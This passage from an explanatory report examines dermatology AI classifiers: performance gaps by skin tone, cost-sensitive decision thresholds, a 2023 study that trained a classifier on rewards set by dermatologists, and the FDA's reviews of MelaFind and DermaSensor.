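The final version of the collection has 656 images. *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022) reports that dermatologists, too, did worse on dark skin and on uncommon diseases. Further training on DDI images closed the programs' gap between light and dark skin. This suggests that the cause can be fixed, but the gap remains in any product whose maker hasn't done the extra training.

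A later study, *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), suggests that skin tone may matter less than unfamiliar disease. The researchers trained only a simple final layer on each image set, keeping the rest of each of four networks fixed. On DDI, balanced accuracy differed by 0.10 to 0.18 between the best and worst skin-tone groups, and was sometimes lowest for the lightest skin. When they moved the cancer-trained network to a collection dominated by rashes, infections and other conditions outside its training, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.21.

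The comparison is imperfect because the skin-tone test had two possible answers while the disease tests had seven or eight, as Kunwor and colleagues acknowledge, and because each skin-tone group had only 55 to 77 test images. A difference in training may also explain why their gap was small and the 2021 gap was large. They trained their final layer on DDI images, including images of dark skin, whereas the 2021 study tested programs as their makers supplied them. The 2021 design is closer to the situation of a hospital buying a finished product.

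Pooled evidence supports a moderate difference in classifier performance between lighter and darker skin. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (2025) combined six studies and found an AUC of 0.89 for Fitzpatrick skin types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI. Rikhye and colleagues found no link between skin type and errors, but only 63 of their patients with a recorded skin type were in the two darkest groups.

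Better data on skin tone are arriving slowly. More than 30% of the roughly 17,000 images in Fitzpatrick17k are mislabeled, according to *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification* (2026), and the subset checked by experts has 364 images. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* adds that dermoscopy studies rarely report sensitivity separately by skin type. The Fitzpatrick scale is also a poor measure of skin tone, since it was not designed to measure skin tone in general, as *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026) notes. All of these skin-tone results concern ranking or accuracy, so they don't establish whether a score of 5% means the same thing on dark skin as on light skin.

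### Scoring calibration where the decisions fall

A classifier can rank patients better in one group than in another and still be worse calibrated for the first group. Flores and colleagues, a team led from MIT, give the example of a standard intensive-care score that predicts which patients will die in hospital. The score had a higher AUC for African American patients than for white patients, but its probabilities were badly wrong for African American patients and almost exactly right for white patients. Anyone who checked only the AUC would have worried about the white patients instead. The public sample was too small to support a general conclusion.

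Their 2025 proposal is a single measure that counts both kinds of failure in the same unit and ignores errors that can't affect a decision. The user fixes the cost ratio, and with it the threshold, and then names the lowest and highest prevalence that the program might meet. The measure is the average net benefit over that range:

average net benefit = 1 / (B − A) × ∫ NB(λ) dλ, from λ = A to λ = B.

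Here λ is the log odds of the prevalence, A and B are its lowest and highest values, and NB(λ) is the net benefit at that prevalence after the odds correction. This version of net benefit credits correct discharges instead of subtracting unneeded referrals, but both versions rank programs in the same order at any given prevalence. Averaging over log odds keeps high prevalences from dominating the result. For a range from 1% to 10%, prevalences from 1% to about 3.2% count as much as those from 3.2% to 10%.

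Suppose a hospital refers patients whose risk is at least 2%, expects a prevalence between 1% and 10%, and uses a program trained at 20% prevalence. If prevalence turns out to be 1%, the odds correction makes a raw score of 34% equivalent to a risk of 2%. If prevalence is 10%, a raw score of 4.4% is enough. Anywhere in the expected range, the hospital refers patients who score above 34% and sends home those who score below 4.4%. A wrong score can change what happens to the patient only between 4.4% and 34%.

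The integral has a simple solution, a weighted form of the logarithmic loss in which every score outside the relevant range is moved to the nearest end of that range. The logarithmic loss is a standard penalty that grows as the program gives less probability to the true answer. An analyst can compute the weighted loss one patient at a time. Comparing the result with that of a perfectly recalibrated copy of the program also shows how much net benefit the hospital loses through wrong probabilities and how much through poor ranking. Recalibration can recover the first loss, but reducing the second requires a better program.

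The proposal has limits, several of which Flores and colleagues list. The estimates become unstable when one error costs far more than the other, as it does in skin cancer. Letting both the cost ratio and the prevalence vary makes the mathematics unwieldy. The measure also covers only two actions, so it can't score a rule that chooses among discharge, cream and surgery. Its example came from intensive care. It also assumes that each type of lesion looks the same everywhere and that only the proportions differ. In the smartphone experiment, about three-quarters of the decline remained after Shakir and colleagues equalised the proportions. A hospital would therefore need labelled images of its own patients' lesions, taken with its own cameras, before it could trust the result.

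## The experiment in which dermatologists wrote the costs

The worked examples so far used invented losses. In *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, published in July 2023, Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues used losses that specialists had written for the experiment. The team of computer scientists and dermatologists tested whether a classifier gives better advice if its training takes account of how much harm each mistake does. Newer networks have overtaken theirs, but the experiment still matters because they tried the specialists' losses both in training and afterwards on a finished classifier.

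### The reward table

Barata and colleagues first trained an ordinary classifier on HAM10000 to choose among seven diagnoses. The training gave diagnoses extra weight for being rare but not for being dangerous. On 1,511 test images, the classifier recognised 61.4% of the melanomas, which they considered too few for clinical use.

Three dermatologists, Harald Kittler, Philipp Tschandl and Veronica Rotemberg, then agreed on a reward table. It has a row for each true diagnosis and a column for each possible answer. Right answers earn rewards and wrong ones earn penalties, with sizes that depend on the type of cancer. The table is a loss matrix with the signs reversed. All three also co-wrote the study, so the people who set the rewards and penalties helped to design the test.

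A table for seven diagnoses has 49 entries, many of which describe mistakes that hardly matter. If a program classifies a mole as a harmless cluster of blood vessels, the doctor leaves it alone either way. A table with actions as its columns is smaller and reflects the harm more directly. Barata and colleagues used such tables later in the study.

To train on the table they used deep Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and reward that became famous for mastering video games. They put a small second network on top of the classifier. For each training image, this network receives the classifier's seven probabilities and its internal description of the image, and estimates the reward for each possible answer. Usually it gives the answer with the highest estimate, but sometimes it tries another at random. It then looks up the actual reward in the table and moves its estimate towards that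 figure. If all goes well, the estimate for answer a to image x approaches

Q(x, a) = Σ P(y | x) × reward(y, a),

where the sum runs over the possible true diagnoses y.

Unlike a move in a video game, which changes what happens next, an answer about one lesion has no effect on the next lesion. This is probably why Barata and colleagues found that the length of the training sequences made little difference. The model is learning the expected-loss calculation from the first section through examples. A hospital with trustworthy probabilities could multiply them by the dermatologists' table and get the same answers without training anything.

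### More melanomas, more mistakes

The reward-trained network recognised 79.5% of the melanomas. Most of the gain came from melanomas that the ordinary classifier had called naevi.

| | Ordinary classifier | Reward-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas recognised (of 171) | 105 | 136 |
| Basal cell carcinomas recognised (of 93) | 74 | 81 |
| Wrong answers (of 1,511) | 298 | 333 |

Barata and colleagues write that the network maintained its accuracy, and their average rose from 77.8% to 79.2%. But that figure averages the rates for seven types of lesion, so 35 vascular lesions count as much as 908 naevi. The share of all lesions classified correctly fell from 80.3% to 78.0%. The program recognised 38 more cancers and made 73 more mistakes on other lesions, or about two for each additional cancer recognised. Most dermatologists would gladly accept that exchange, and a program trained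 on unequal costs should make it.

Barata and colleagues report in their methods that they tried other versions of the table, which produced only minor changes or worse results. This is more worrying, because a hospital that doubled the penalty for a missed melanoma would expect the program to flag noticeably more lesions. If the program's decisions barely change, the table is a poor way to control it, however carefully the dermatologists filled it in.

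### Eighty-nine dermatologists

Between November 2022 and February 2023, 89 dermatologists took an online test, which they could repeat with new images. Each round had ten images: three naevi, two melanomas and one of each of the other five diagnoses. For each image, the dermatologists gave a diagnosis and chose whether to dismiss, monitor, locally treat or excise the lesion. They answered again after seeing the probabilities from one of the two programs.

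| | Unaided | With the ordinary classifier | With the reward-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 68.0% | 75.3% | 79.9% |
| Melanomas recognised | 62.4% | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Best management chosen, all lesions | 57.4% | 61.7% | 65.3% |
| Best management chosen, melanomas | 70.1% | 73.4% | 86.4% |

The improvement for melanoma is large, but one in five test images showed a melanoma, which favoured a program that tends to diagnose melanoma. In a clinic where melanoma is rare, the same tendency would produce many more false alarms for each melanoma found.

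The management scores also depend on hindsight. Barata and colleagues counted excision as the best choice for melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, local treatment for actinic keratosis, and dismissal for everything benign. A dermatologist who excised a suspicious mole therefore lost a mark if it proved harmless, even if an 8% risk of melanoma had made excision the sensible decision. The researchers also counted every departure from the best choice equally, although they had collected the costs of different mistakes.

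Barata and colleagues suggest that the dermatologists improved because the reward-trained network was less overconfident. Their evidence is the entropy of its probabilities, a measure of how widely a program spreads its bets:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p,

summed over the seven diagnoses. Entropy is zero if one diagnosis gets 100% and about 2.8 bits if all seven get equal shares. The median rose from 0.30 bits, roughly a 95% to 5% split between two diagnoses, to 1.46 bits. Among wrong answers it rose from 1.13 to 1.81 bits.

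Higher entropy doesn't mean better calibration, because entropy is calculated from the probabilities alone, without the lesions' actual diagnoses. Suppose a program gives one diagnosis 75% and divides the rest equally among the other six. The entropy is about 1.5 bits, the same as if it gave one diagnosis 50% and two others 25% each. If the leading diagnosis is right three times in four, the 75% is well calibrated and the 50% is far too low. A reliability diagram would show this difference.

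The meaning of the percentages is also somewhat unclear. The second network estimates rewards, so a melanoma percentage from its output reflects both how likely melanoma is and how much harm missing it would do. A dermatologist who reads "40% melanoma" as a probability, and then adds the usual caution about melanoma, counts the harm twice. Double counting may help a tired reader notice a melanoma, but the percentage is not comparable with a 2% threshold.

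### Thresholds against training

In the last part of the study, Barata and colleagues asked 12 experienced dermatologists for thresholds and reward tables in three clinical scenarios, and ten gave complete answers. The researchers then compared three ways of making decisions. The naive rule acts on the classifier's most likely diagnosis, and the threshold rule applies the experts' thresholds to the same classifier's probabilities. The third method uses networks trained on the experts' rewards.

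In the simplest scenario, the only choices were to dismiss or excise. The naive rule excised 78.2% of the malignant lesions (Barata and colleagues count actinic keratoses as malignant), the threshold rule 88.9% and the reward-trained network 88.0%. For melanoma alone, the figures were 68.4%, 85.4% and 82.5%, and the difference between the last two could easily be chance. Nearly all the benefit came from using the costs, and the choice between the two methods of using them made little difference.

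The second scenario covered all seven diagnoses and added local treatment. The threshold rule always compared the probability of melanoma with the threshold for excision first, then checked the overall probability of malignancy, and then checked basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis separately. The thresholds and rewards were medians of the ten experts' answers.

| Rule | Malignant lesions mismanaged (of 307) | Share |
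|---|---|---|
| Naive | 67 | 21.8% |
| Reward-trained network | 41 | 13.4% |
| Thresholds | 16 | 5.2% |

The simple rule, which needed no training, mismanaged fewer than half as many malignant lesions as the network trained with rewards. The difference is too large to be due to chance.

In theory there should have been no gap, since a set of costs determines the best thresholds. According to *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026), Elkan also showed that changing the mix of training examples is equivalent to moving the threshold. The gap may have arisen because the second network learned its estimates imperfectly, or because the experts expressed different preferences in their thresholds than in their rewards. Someone can easily state a 5% threshold and then fill in a table that implies 15%, and a comparison between the two would partly measure that inconsistency.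 Multiplying the ordinary classifier's probabilities by the same reward table would have distinguished between these explanations.

The 5.2% also covers only malignant lesions. A rule can mismanage fewer of those by operating on more harmless ones, so this figure alone doesn't establish which rule did the least harm overall. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that costs have to go into the training. Barata and colleagues list the need to retrain as a limitation of their method and say that reinforcement learning is not necessarily the best solution. A hospital that revises the cost it assigns to a missed melanoma can change a threshold the same afternoon, but a retrained network is a new program that someone has to test again.

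DEXI, the subject of *A Comparison of Skin Lesions’ Diagnoses*, is a more recent classifier that shows how this works in practice. This commercial program from Canfield Scientific gives each lesion a malignancy score from 0 to 10. In *External Validation and Characterization of a Convolutional Neural Network*, Serra-García, Ferrera and colleagues (2026) tested it at three cut-offs on high-risk patients in Barcelona. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

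| Cut-off | Melanomas flagged (of 117) | Naevi flagged (of 2,878) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 102 | 775 |
| 2.5 | 91 | about 389 |
| 3.5 | 75 | about 236 |

Raising the cut-off from 1.5 to 2.5 spares about 386 naevi and misses 11 more melanomas, or 35 naevi for each melanoma. Raising it again to 3.5 spares about 153 naevi and misses another 16 melanomas, or roughly ten for each. Among these three settings, a clinic with a cost ratio above 35 should therefore choose 1.5, one with a ratio between 10 and 35 should choose 2.5, and only a clinic with a ratio below 10 should choose 3.5. The program is the same in all three cases. (The ratios apply to this collection, in which 3.9% of the lesions were melanomas, and they treat a flag as if it always led to a procedure.)

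The clinic would still need to check the cut-offs for the specific disease it wants to catch. With a cut-off of 1.5, DEXI caught 95% of malignant lesions in its own test set and 94.9% in Barcelona. But most of the malignant lesions in Barcelona were basal cell carcinomas, and the program caught only 87.2% of the melanomas. Serra-García and colleagues recommend using the program cautiously, as an aid to the doctor.

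### What the median hides

In the third scenario, patients at high risk of melanoma each had many moles, and the doctor could also monitor a lesion by photographing it again later. Barata and colleagues used 7,375 lesions from 524 patients in Vienna. All but 55 were benign, and those 55 were melanomas at the earliest stages, when they closely resemble moles. The researchers tried the threshold rule with the median of the experts' thresholds and with the lowest.

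| Rule | Melanomas excised (of 55) | Patients losing more than three benign lesions (of 524) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 5 | 2 |
| Median threshold | 14 | 13 |
| Lowest threshold | 27 | 98 |
| Reward-trained network | 34 | 23 |

Moving from the median to the lowest threshold nearly doubles the number of melanomas excised. It also means that almost one patient in five has more than three harmless lesions removed, compared with one in forty at the median. Both thresholds come from experienced specialists considering the same kind of patient, but the median result alone doesn't show how much they disagreed.

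Another sign of the disagreement is the wide 95% confidence interval for the threshold rule's 88.9% in the first scenario. It runs from 80.9% to 96.9%, or eight points either way. With 307 malignant lesions, sampling error would account for only about three and a half points. Much of the rest presumably comes from the experts, whose ten thresholds led to quite different numbers of excisions. The interval for the reward-trained networks is narrower, at about four and a half points either way. Either the experts agreed more when they wrote rewards, or training reduced the effect of their differences.

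Taking the median of each entry in a reward table can also produce a cost ratio that no expert gave. Suppose three experts score the harms of an unneeded excision and a missed melanoma as 1 and 50, 2 and 100, and 10 and 20. Two of them have a cost ratio of 50 and the third has a ratio of 2. The median entries are 2 and 50, which give a ratio of 25 and a threshold of about 4%, although the scores of two of the three experts imply about 2%. Asking everyone to use the same scale reduces this problem, and taking the median of the ratios avoids it for a simple table. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* proposes using disagreement to derive a separate cost for each case.

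The reward-trained network looks by far the best in this scenario. It would have excised 34 melanomas, monitored 11 and dismissed ten. It would also have monitored 3,045 benign lesions, nearly six per patient. Barata and colleagues compare this to the way expert clinicians follow high-risk patients, but someone would have to provide the follow-up appointments.

But the comparison favoured this network. Barata and colleagues trained it on the Vienna patients themselves, testing it each time on patients they had held back. The network also received each lesion's features relative to the average of the same patient's other lesions, which helps because a melanoma often stands out from its neighbours. The threshold rule used only the original classifier, which was trained on HAM10000, and had no information about the patient's other lesions. Local data and the comparison with other lesions may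 explain much of the network's advantage, and a hospital could use both and still keep its costs in a separate table.

All three scenarios used stored images, so no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Only 786 of the 1,511 test images in the first two scenarios had a diagnosis from routine pathology. For most of the others, the diagnosis came from expert consensus or from follow-up that showed no change. The prospective study of ADAE by Marchetti and colleagues, published the same month, was a stricter test of a decision rule. Barata and colleagues acknowledge that they asked only physicians for their preferences and hope that doctors and patients will one day write the tables together.

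### Costs in later research

Few later researchers asked clinicians for a table of harms. *Optimal Model Selection for Conformalized Robust Optimization* (2025) applies a loss matrix to HAM10000 to simulate medical costs, but uses only two diagnostic categories, naevus and "others". Melanomas and harmless seborrhoeic keratoses both fall under "others", so the matrix assigns them the same losses.

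*Pandora's Regret* (2026) takes its costs from American medical fees. A visit to a dermatologist costs $75.15, which is the whole cost for four of the seven diagnoses, including naevi and actinic keratoses. A suspected melanoma costs more because it also needs a biopsy. Anyone can look up these figures, but they cover the expense of investigating a suspicion and leave out the harm of missing a melanoma.

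Researchers have since applied reinforcement learning to models that combine images and text. *Skin-R1* (2025) describes one that writes out its reasoning before naming a disease. Its training rewards it for using the correct format, placing the disease correctly in a tree of diseases, and distinguishing malignant from benign. Such rewards encourage right answers in general, whereas the dermatologists' 2023 table set out how bad each wrong answer was.

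Other researchers let the program pass difficult cases to a person. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) supports this option by arguing that fixed cost thresholds can't guarantee error rates when the probabilities are poorly calibrated. This objection also applies to the 2023 threshold rule and is the main argument against relying on thresholds alone.

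The benefit of passing uncertain cases to doctors depends on how many cases a clinic can review. In *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images*, a skin-cancer classifier was right on 89.7% of all lesions. When the researchers set aside the 10% it was least certain about, its accuracy on the rest rose to 93.2%, and when they set aside 20%, it rose to 95.1%. Per 1,000 lesions, the first 100 sent to a doctor include about 42 of the classifier's 103 errors, and the next 100 include about 22. Sensitivity for melanoma also rose among the remaining lesions, but the classifier still got some of them wrong with high confidence. The researchers call these cut-offs exploratory and leave hospitals to set their own according to their staffing and the number of missed cancers they can accept.

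Deciding which cases a doctor should see requires considering the costs of errors as well as the program's uncertainty. *Enhancing skin lesion classification* (2025) describes a system that keeps the program's confident answers and replaces the others with experts' assessments. If the program gave a lesion a 92% chance of being benign and an 8% chance of being melanoma, its answer could easily count as confident, even though a missed melanoma does so much harm that discharging the patient would be wrong. A system that considered costs would refer the patient to a doctor or straight to surgery.

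The closest successor to the 2023 experiment is *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, from November 2026, which leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged and applies the costs afterwards. It builds on conformal prediction, which gives each patient a set of possible diagnoses and guarantees that the sets contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. The guarantee is an average over all patients, so if melanomas make up 4% of the lesions, the sets could omit the right diagnosis for every melanoma and still meet the 95% target. Even a set that includes melanoma may lead to the wrong action. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* therefore adds a penalty for specified severe errors, such as sending a melanoma to routine follow-up, and checks how often they happen.

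Such a check needs many melanomas. For one of its decision rules, the paper lists the melanoma group as "insufficient", presumably because there were too few cases to certify anything. Suppose a hospital wants 95% confidence that its rule sends fewer than 5% of melanomas to routine follow-up. Even if the rule makes no mistakes, the hospital needs 59 melanomas, since 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times is just under 0.05. For a limit of 1%, it needs 299. The Vienna collection of 7,375 lesions contained 55 melanomas.

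## MelaFind and DermaSensor in the United States

MELA Sciences' MelaFind combined a hand-held camera, which took ten pictures of a pigmented lesion in colours from blue to near infrared, with a computer that labelled the lesion "positive" or "negative". The company planned for at least 93 melanomas in its main trial, well above the 59 needed to support a miss rate of at most 5%, and ended up with 114. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved MelaFind in November 2011 for dermatologists who were unsure whether to biopsy. In January 2024 it authorised DermaSensor, a light probe for doctors who are not dermatologists. Both devices catch nearly all cancers but give a negative result for few harmless lesions.

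### The MelaFind trial

The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2011) describes MelaFind's main trial. Between January 2007 and July 2008, dermatologists at seven American sites enrolled 1,383 patients with 1,831 pigmented lesions. The dermatologists had already decided to remove every lesion, so pathologists could check MelaFind's answer for each one. Melanoma counted as a positive diagnosis, and so did "high-grade" lesions, which are moles so abnormal that doctors worry about them almost as much. Both a usable image and a diagnosis were available for 1,632 lesions.

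| | Melanoma or high-grade lesion | Other lesion |
|---|---|---|
| MelaFind positive | 172 | 1,300 |
| MelaFind negative | 3 | 157 |

The sensitivity was 98.3% and the specificity 10.8%. MelaFind flagged nine lesions in ten.

The company had set two targets, both for lesions that the dermatologist had not already labelled a definite melanoma. The first was a sensitivity for melanoma of at least 95%, with 95% confidence. MelaFind caught 112 of 114 melanomas, and the company calculated a one-sided lower confidence limit of 95.1%, which met the target. The device would have missed the target under the FDA's stricter two-sided 95% interval, which had a lower limit of 94.1%.

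The second target was a higher specificity than the dermatologists'. MelaFind achieved 10.6% against their 5.5%, but the target was easy to meet. The dermatologists had chosen every lesion for removal, and the trial credited them with a correct negative only if they had ruled out melanoma and were removing the lesion for another reason, such as the patient's worry.

These figures leave out 162 lesions that the device could not evaluate because of hair, bubbles, faulty images and similar problems. Thirty of them were melanomas or high-grade lesions. Counting those 30 as misses lowers sensitivity to 172 out of 205, or 84%. A careful user would not have missed them all, since the label's instructions were to consider a biopsy when MelaFind gave no reading.

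### A close vote and a short career

In November 2010, the FDA's outside advisers voted 10 to 6 that MelaFind was safe. FDAnews' *Despite FDA Concerns, Panel Backs Mela Sciences’ Device* (2010) reports that they also voted 8 to 6 that it was effective, with two abstentions, and 8 to 7 that its benefits outweighed its risks, with one abstention. The advisers feared that doctors without dermatology training would use it on the wrong lesions, and that a negative reading would lead a dermatologist to skip a biopsy the patient needed. The FDA responded by restricting the device to trained dermatologists and excluding lesions that already looked like melanoma. The FDA's account of the advisers' concerns does not mention the 1,300 false alarms.

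A second study suggested that MelaFind, despite its false alarms, might catch more melanomas than dermatologists do. The company showed 110 dermatologists photographs and case histories of 65 melanomas and 65 other lesions from the trial and asked which they would biopsy. On average, they caught 72% of the melanomas and cleared 51% of the other lesions. MelaFind caught 97% and cleared 9%. If melanoma were as common as in the main trial, switching from the average dermatologist to MelaFind would mean about 19 more unneeded biopsies for each additional melanoma found.

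But four of the dermatologists caught at least 95% of the melanomas with an average specificity of 10%, so a dermatologist who biopsied nearly every lesion could do as well as the machine. The dermatologists in the study also worked from photographs, and the FDA notes that nobody had compared decisions made this way with decisions made in person.

The FDA approved MelaFind on the condition that the company run a further study on whether it raised doctors' sensitivity without adding many false positives. Syfrah, a website that copies entries from the trial registry, lists that study as terminated. Later the company's screen also showed a probability and a histogram, which might have let dermatologists apply their own thresholds. According to an FDA recall record, MelaFind was recalled because this display lacked approval.

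Clinics gave up MelaFind mainly because of its false alarms. Maral Skelsey, a skin cancer specialist who had used it, called it "unusable" because of the number of false positives and the limits on where on the body it worked, according to MDedge's *Devices to detect skin cancer*. Dermatology Times' *AI-Enabled Devices Equip PCPs to Provide Specialty Care* also attributes its discontinuation to low specificity, unnecessary biopsies and limited clinical use. Nevisense, which measures a lesion's electrical impedance and was approved in 2017, stayed on the market with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 34% for melanoma.

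### The 2022 panel

In July 2022 the FDA asked its advisers how accurate future skin-lesion devices should be. The FDA's presentation, *Introduction and Panel Overview* (Chen and Bai, 2022), set out possible goals of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity for melanoma, and 80% for both measures for basal cell and squamous cell carcinoma. The FDA reasoned that missing a melanoma is worse than missing a carcinoma, and that missing any cancer is worse than a false alarm. One slide describes how developers choose an operating point: "Lock preset sensitivity; specificity follows." Developers who do this fix the sensitivity first and accept the number of false alarms that results.

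The panel declined to endorse any figures. The Hospitalist (2022) quotes its chairman, the surgeon Hobart Harris: "No one seems to be comfortable with providing or preordaining" such targets. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary General and Plastic Surgery Devices Advisory Committee Meeting* (2022), the members agreed that the risks of false negatives are very high, but they also wanted the FDA to weigh the cost and psychological impact of false positives. They preferred to ask whether a device improves a doctor's decisions or benefits patients, and they wanted higher accuracy from devices that work without a doctor.

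One of the panellists was Veronica Rotemberg, who contributed to the reward table that Barata and colleagues published a year later. She pointed out that nobody knew how many more biopsies a device with 80% specificity would cause, because nobody knew how often dermatologists would overrule it. This is a good reason to distrust fixed targets, but without some number, a company can't tell in advance how many false alarms are too many.

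On the second day the FDA proposed to move MelaFind and Nevisense from class III, its strictest category, to class II. A class III device needs a full application of its own. The maker of a class II device can usually show instead that the device is substantially equivalent to one already authorised and meets "special controls", a list of requirements for devices of that type. Most panellists thought they had too little information to write such a list. Karla Ballman, a statistician, wanted a clear standard for clinical performance first. The National Center for Health Research objected that nothing guaranteed new devices would be as accurate as the existing ones. According to the FDA's summary of that day, the head of the company that makes Nevisense, which the stricter category would have protected from competitors, also argued for class III. Katalin Roth, a palliative care physician, supported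 class II, saying that melanoma is a terrible disease to miss and that special controls would be enough.

### DermaSensor

Eighteen months later the FDA authorised DermaSensor, a device with a specificity of 20.7%. It shines white light into a lesion through a fibre-optic tip, measures the light that scatters back, and displays "Monitor" or "Investigate Further". With "Investigate Further" it also displays a score from 1 to 10 for how closely the signal resembles that of cancer.

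According to Innolitics' *DEN230008*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, DermaSensor is intended to help doctors who are not dermatologists decide whether to refer a patient aged 40 or over. They should use it only on lesions they already find suspicious, and consider its result together with everything else they know about the patient. They should never use it as a screening tool or as the sole basis for a diagnosis.

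In the pivotal study, 30 primary care physicians at 22 sites in the United States and Australia scanned and biopsied 1,579 suspicious lesions on 1,005 patients. Pathologists found 224 cancers, of which 90 were basal cell carcinomas, 86 were squamous cell carcinomas and 48 were melanomas or severely atypical moles. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Cancers flagged (of 224) | Harmless lesions flagged (of 1,355) |
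|---|---|---|
| DermaSensor | 214 | 1,074 |
| Physicians unaided | about 186 | about 621 |

DermaSensor flagged 28 more cancers than the physicians and 453 more harmless lesions, or 16 for each additional cancer. The FDA estimated that physicians cautious enough to reach the same sensitivity would have cleared only 9.0% of the harmless lesions, so part of the device's advantage comes from being better at distinguishing cancers from harmless lesions. But its much lower specificity comes mostly from where the company set the cut-off.

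The study's two main endpoints were that DermaSensor should have a higher sensitivity than the physicians and that its sensitivity and specificity should add up to more than 100%. The second endpoint only rules out guessing. A device that flags 95% of lesions at random has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 5%, so it would meet this endpoint with one more percentage point of either. DermaSensor's sum was 116%, and the unaided physicians' was 137%.

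Separate reader studies tested how physicians performed with the device's help. Their sensitivity rose from 82.0% to 91.4% in the first study and from 80.5% to 86.3% in another, on pigmented lesions. These figures matter more for patients than the device's own sensitivity, because doctors can ignore the device, as some evidently did.

Negative results were also hard to reproduce. In a test on 64 lesions, repeated scans agreed on a positive result 95% of the time but on a negative result only 46%. A doctor who rescans a lesion after a "Monitor" result may well get "Investigate Further". The FDA found this acceptable given the clinical results and required the company to disclose it in the labelling.

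The FDA reviewed DermaSensor through a route for new kinds of device and placed it in class II with its own special controls. These cover, among other things, electrical safety, the materials that touch the skin, cleaning, and compatibility between hardware and software. The FDA also required follow-up after launch in groups that had contributed few melanomas to the studies. Only seven of the 1,005 patients were Black, and only 18 had the darkest of the six Fitzpatrick skin types. Under the labelling, doctors should base referral of a suspicious pigmented lesion mainly on their own concern when the patient has one of the three darkest skin types.

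In March 2026 the FDA moved the devices for dermatologists to class II, despite the panel's doubts, and set special controls for them too (Federal Register, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices for Melanoma*, 2026). A new device must detect at least 90% of lesions with high metastatic potential, or its maker must justify a lower figure. It must also make doctors more accurate than they are unaided. The order sets no minimum for specificity, dropping the 70% that the FDA had suggested in 2022, and requires only a "clinical justification".

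DermaSensor remains in a separate category. Some commenters wanted the order to cover devices for general practitioners, but the FDA refused, saying that the risks differ by user.

### False alarms per cancer

The number of false alarms for each cancer found depends on the device and on prevalence:

false alarms per cancer = (1 − specificity) / sensitivity × (1 − prevalence) / prevalence.

In the MelaFind trial, where 10.7% of lesions were melanomas or high-grade lesions, the figure was 7.6, or 10.8 if only melanomas count as finds. In the DermaSensor trial, where 14.2% of lesions were cancers, it was 5.0. The table applies the formula to other prevalences.

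| Prevalence | Flag every lesion | MelaFind | DermaSensor | FDA's 2022 suggestion for melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 9 | 8.2 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 5% | 19 | 17 | 16 | 6.3 |
| 2% | 49 | 44 | 41 | 16 |
| 1% | 99 | 90 | 82 | 33 |

The figures for both devices are close to those in the "flag every lesion" column. The restriction to lesions that already look suspicious is important because a doctor who used DermaSensor on lesions with a 2% chance of cancer would refer 41 patients needlessly for each cancer found, eight times as many as in the pivotal study.

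The table probably overstates false alarms where prevalence is low, because the lesions there are often more obviously harmless. When the company tuned its algorithm, specificity was 20.6% on lesions that physicians had biopsied and 33.0% on lesions they had left alone. At 33% specificity, the 41 false alarms would fall to about 34. In the pivotal study, however, false alarms were more common in older patients, who get more skin cancer. The device cleared 23% of harmless lesions in patients in their forties but only 11% in those in their eighties.

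A false alarm also has different consequences with the two devices. With MelaFind it meant a biopsy, while with DermaSensor it means an appointment with a dermatologist, who may look at the lesion and send the patient home.

### What the FDA's acceptance says about costs

The FDA said it accepted 20.7% because it judged a false negative, particularly for melanoma, to be a significantly greater risk than a false positive, and because the device is only one part of the doctor's decision. This explanation doesn't specify the size of the cost ratio between the two errors.

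In the published counts, MelaFind's positive results included 7.6 harmless lesions for each serious one, and its negative results included 52. Using MelaFind is better than biopsying all the lesions or none of them if the cost ratio is between 7.6 and 52. Below that range, it would be better to biopsy none, and above it, to biopsy all. Approval is therefore compatible with a ratio of 10 and with a ratio of 50, which reflect very different views of how bad it is to miss a melanoma. The upper limit is very uncertain because it is based on only three missed lesions.

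DermaSensor's scores allow a closer estimate of the cost ratio. Among lesions with the lowest positive score, 13 were cancers and 189 were harmless, or about 15 harmless lesions for each cancer. Among the lesions marked "Monitor", 10 were cancers and 281 were harmless, or about 28 for each cancer. The cut-off lies between these two groups. If risk rises steadily with the device's output, a doctor who follows the device is acting on a cost ratio between 15 and 28, equivalent to a threshold between about 3% and 6%.

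That range holds only at the study's prevalence. At a prevalence of 2%, the same cut-off implies a ratio between about 118 and 228. The FDA authorised one cut-off for every practice in the country, regardless of prevalence.

The company chose the cut-off, and the FDA decided whether the evidence for it was good enough. The FDA's acceptance does not mean that it compared the cut-off with others and found it best. There is no cost ratio in any of the documents. The cut-off is also hard to change once a device is on sale. According to the March 2026 order, a change would probably need a new clearance, unless the FDA has agreed to a plan for such changes beforehand.

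### Melanomas that would never have done harm

All of these calculations count every melanoma found as a benefit, which critics of heavy biopsying dispute. Some melanomas grow so slowly that the patient would have died of something else without ever noticing them. Finding one of these, which doctors call overdiagnosis, puts the patient through surgery, worry and years of check-ups without benefit. The critics point out that American doctors diagnose far more melanoma than they did in the 1970s, while deaths have changed much less.

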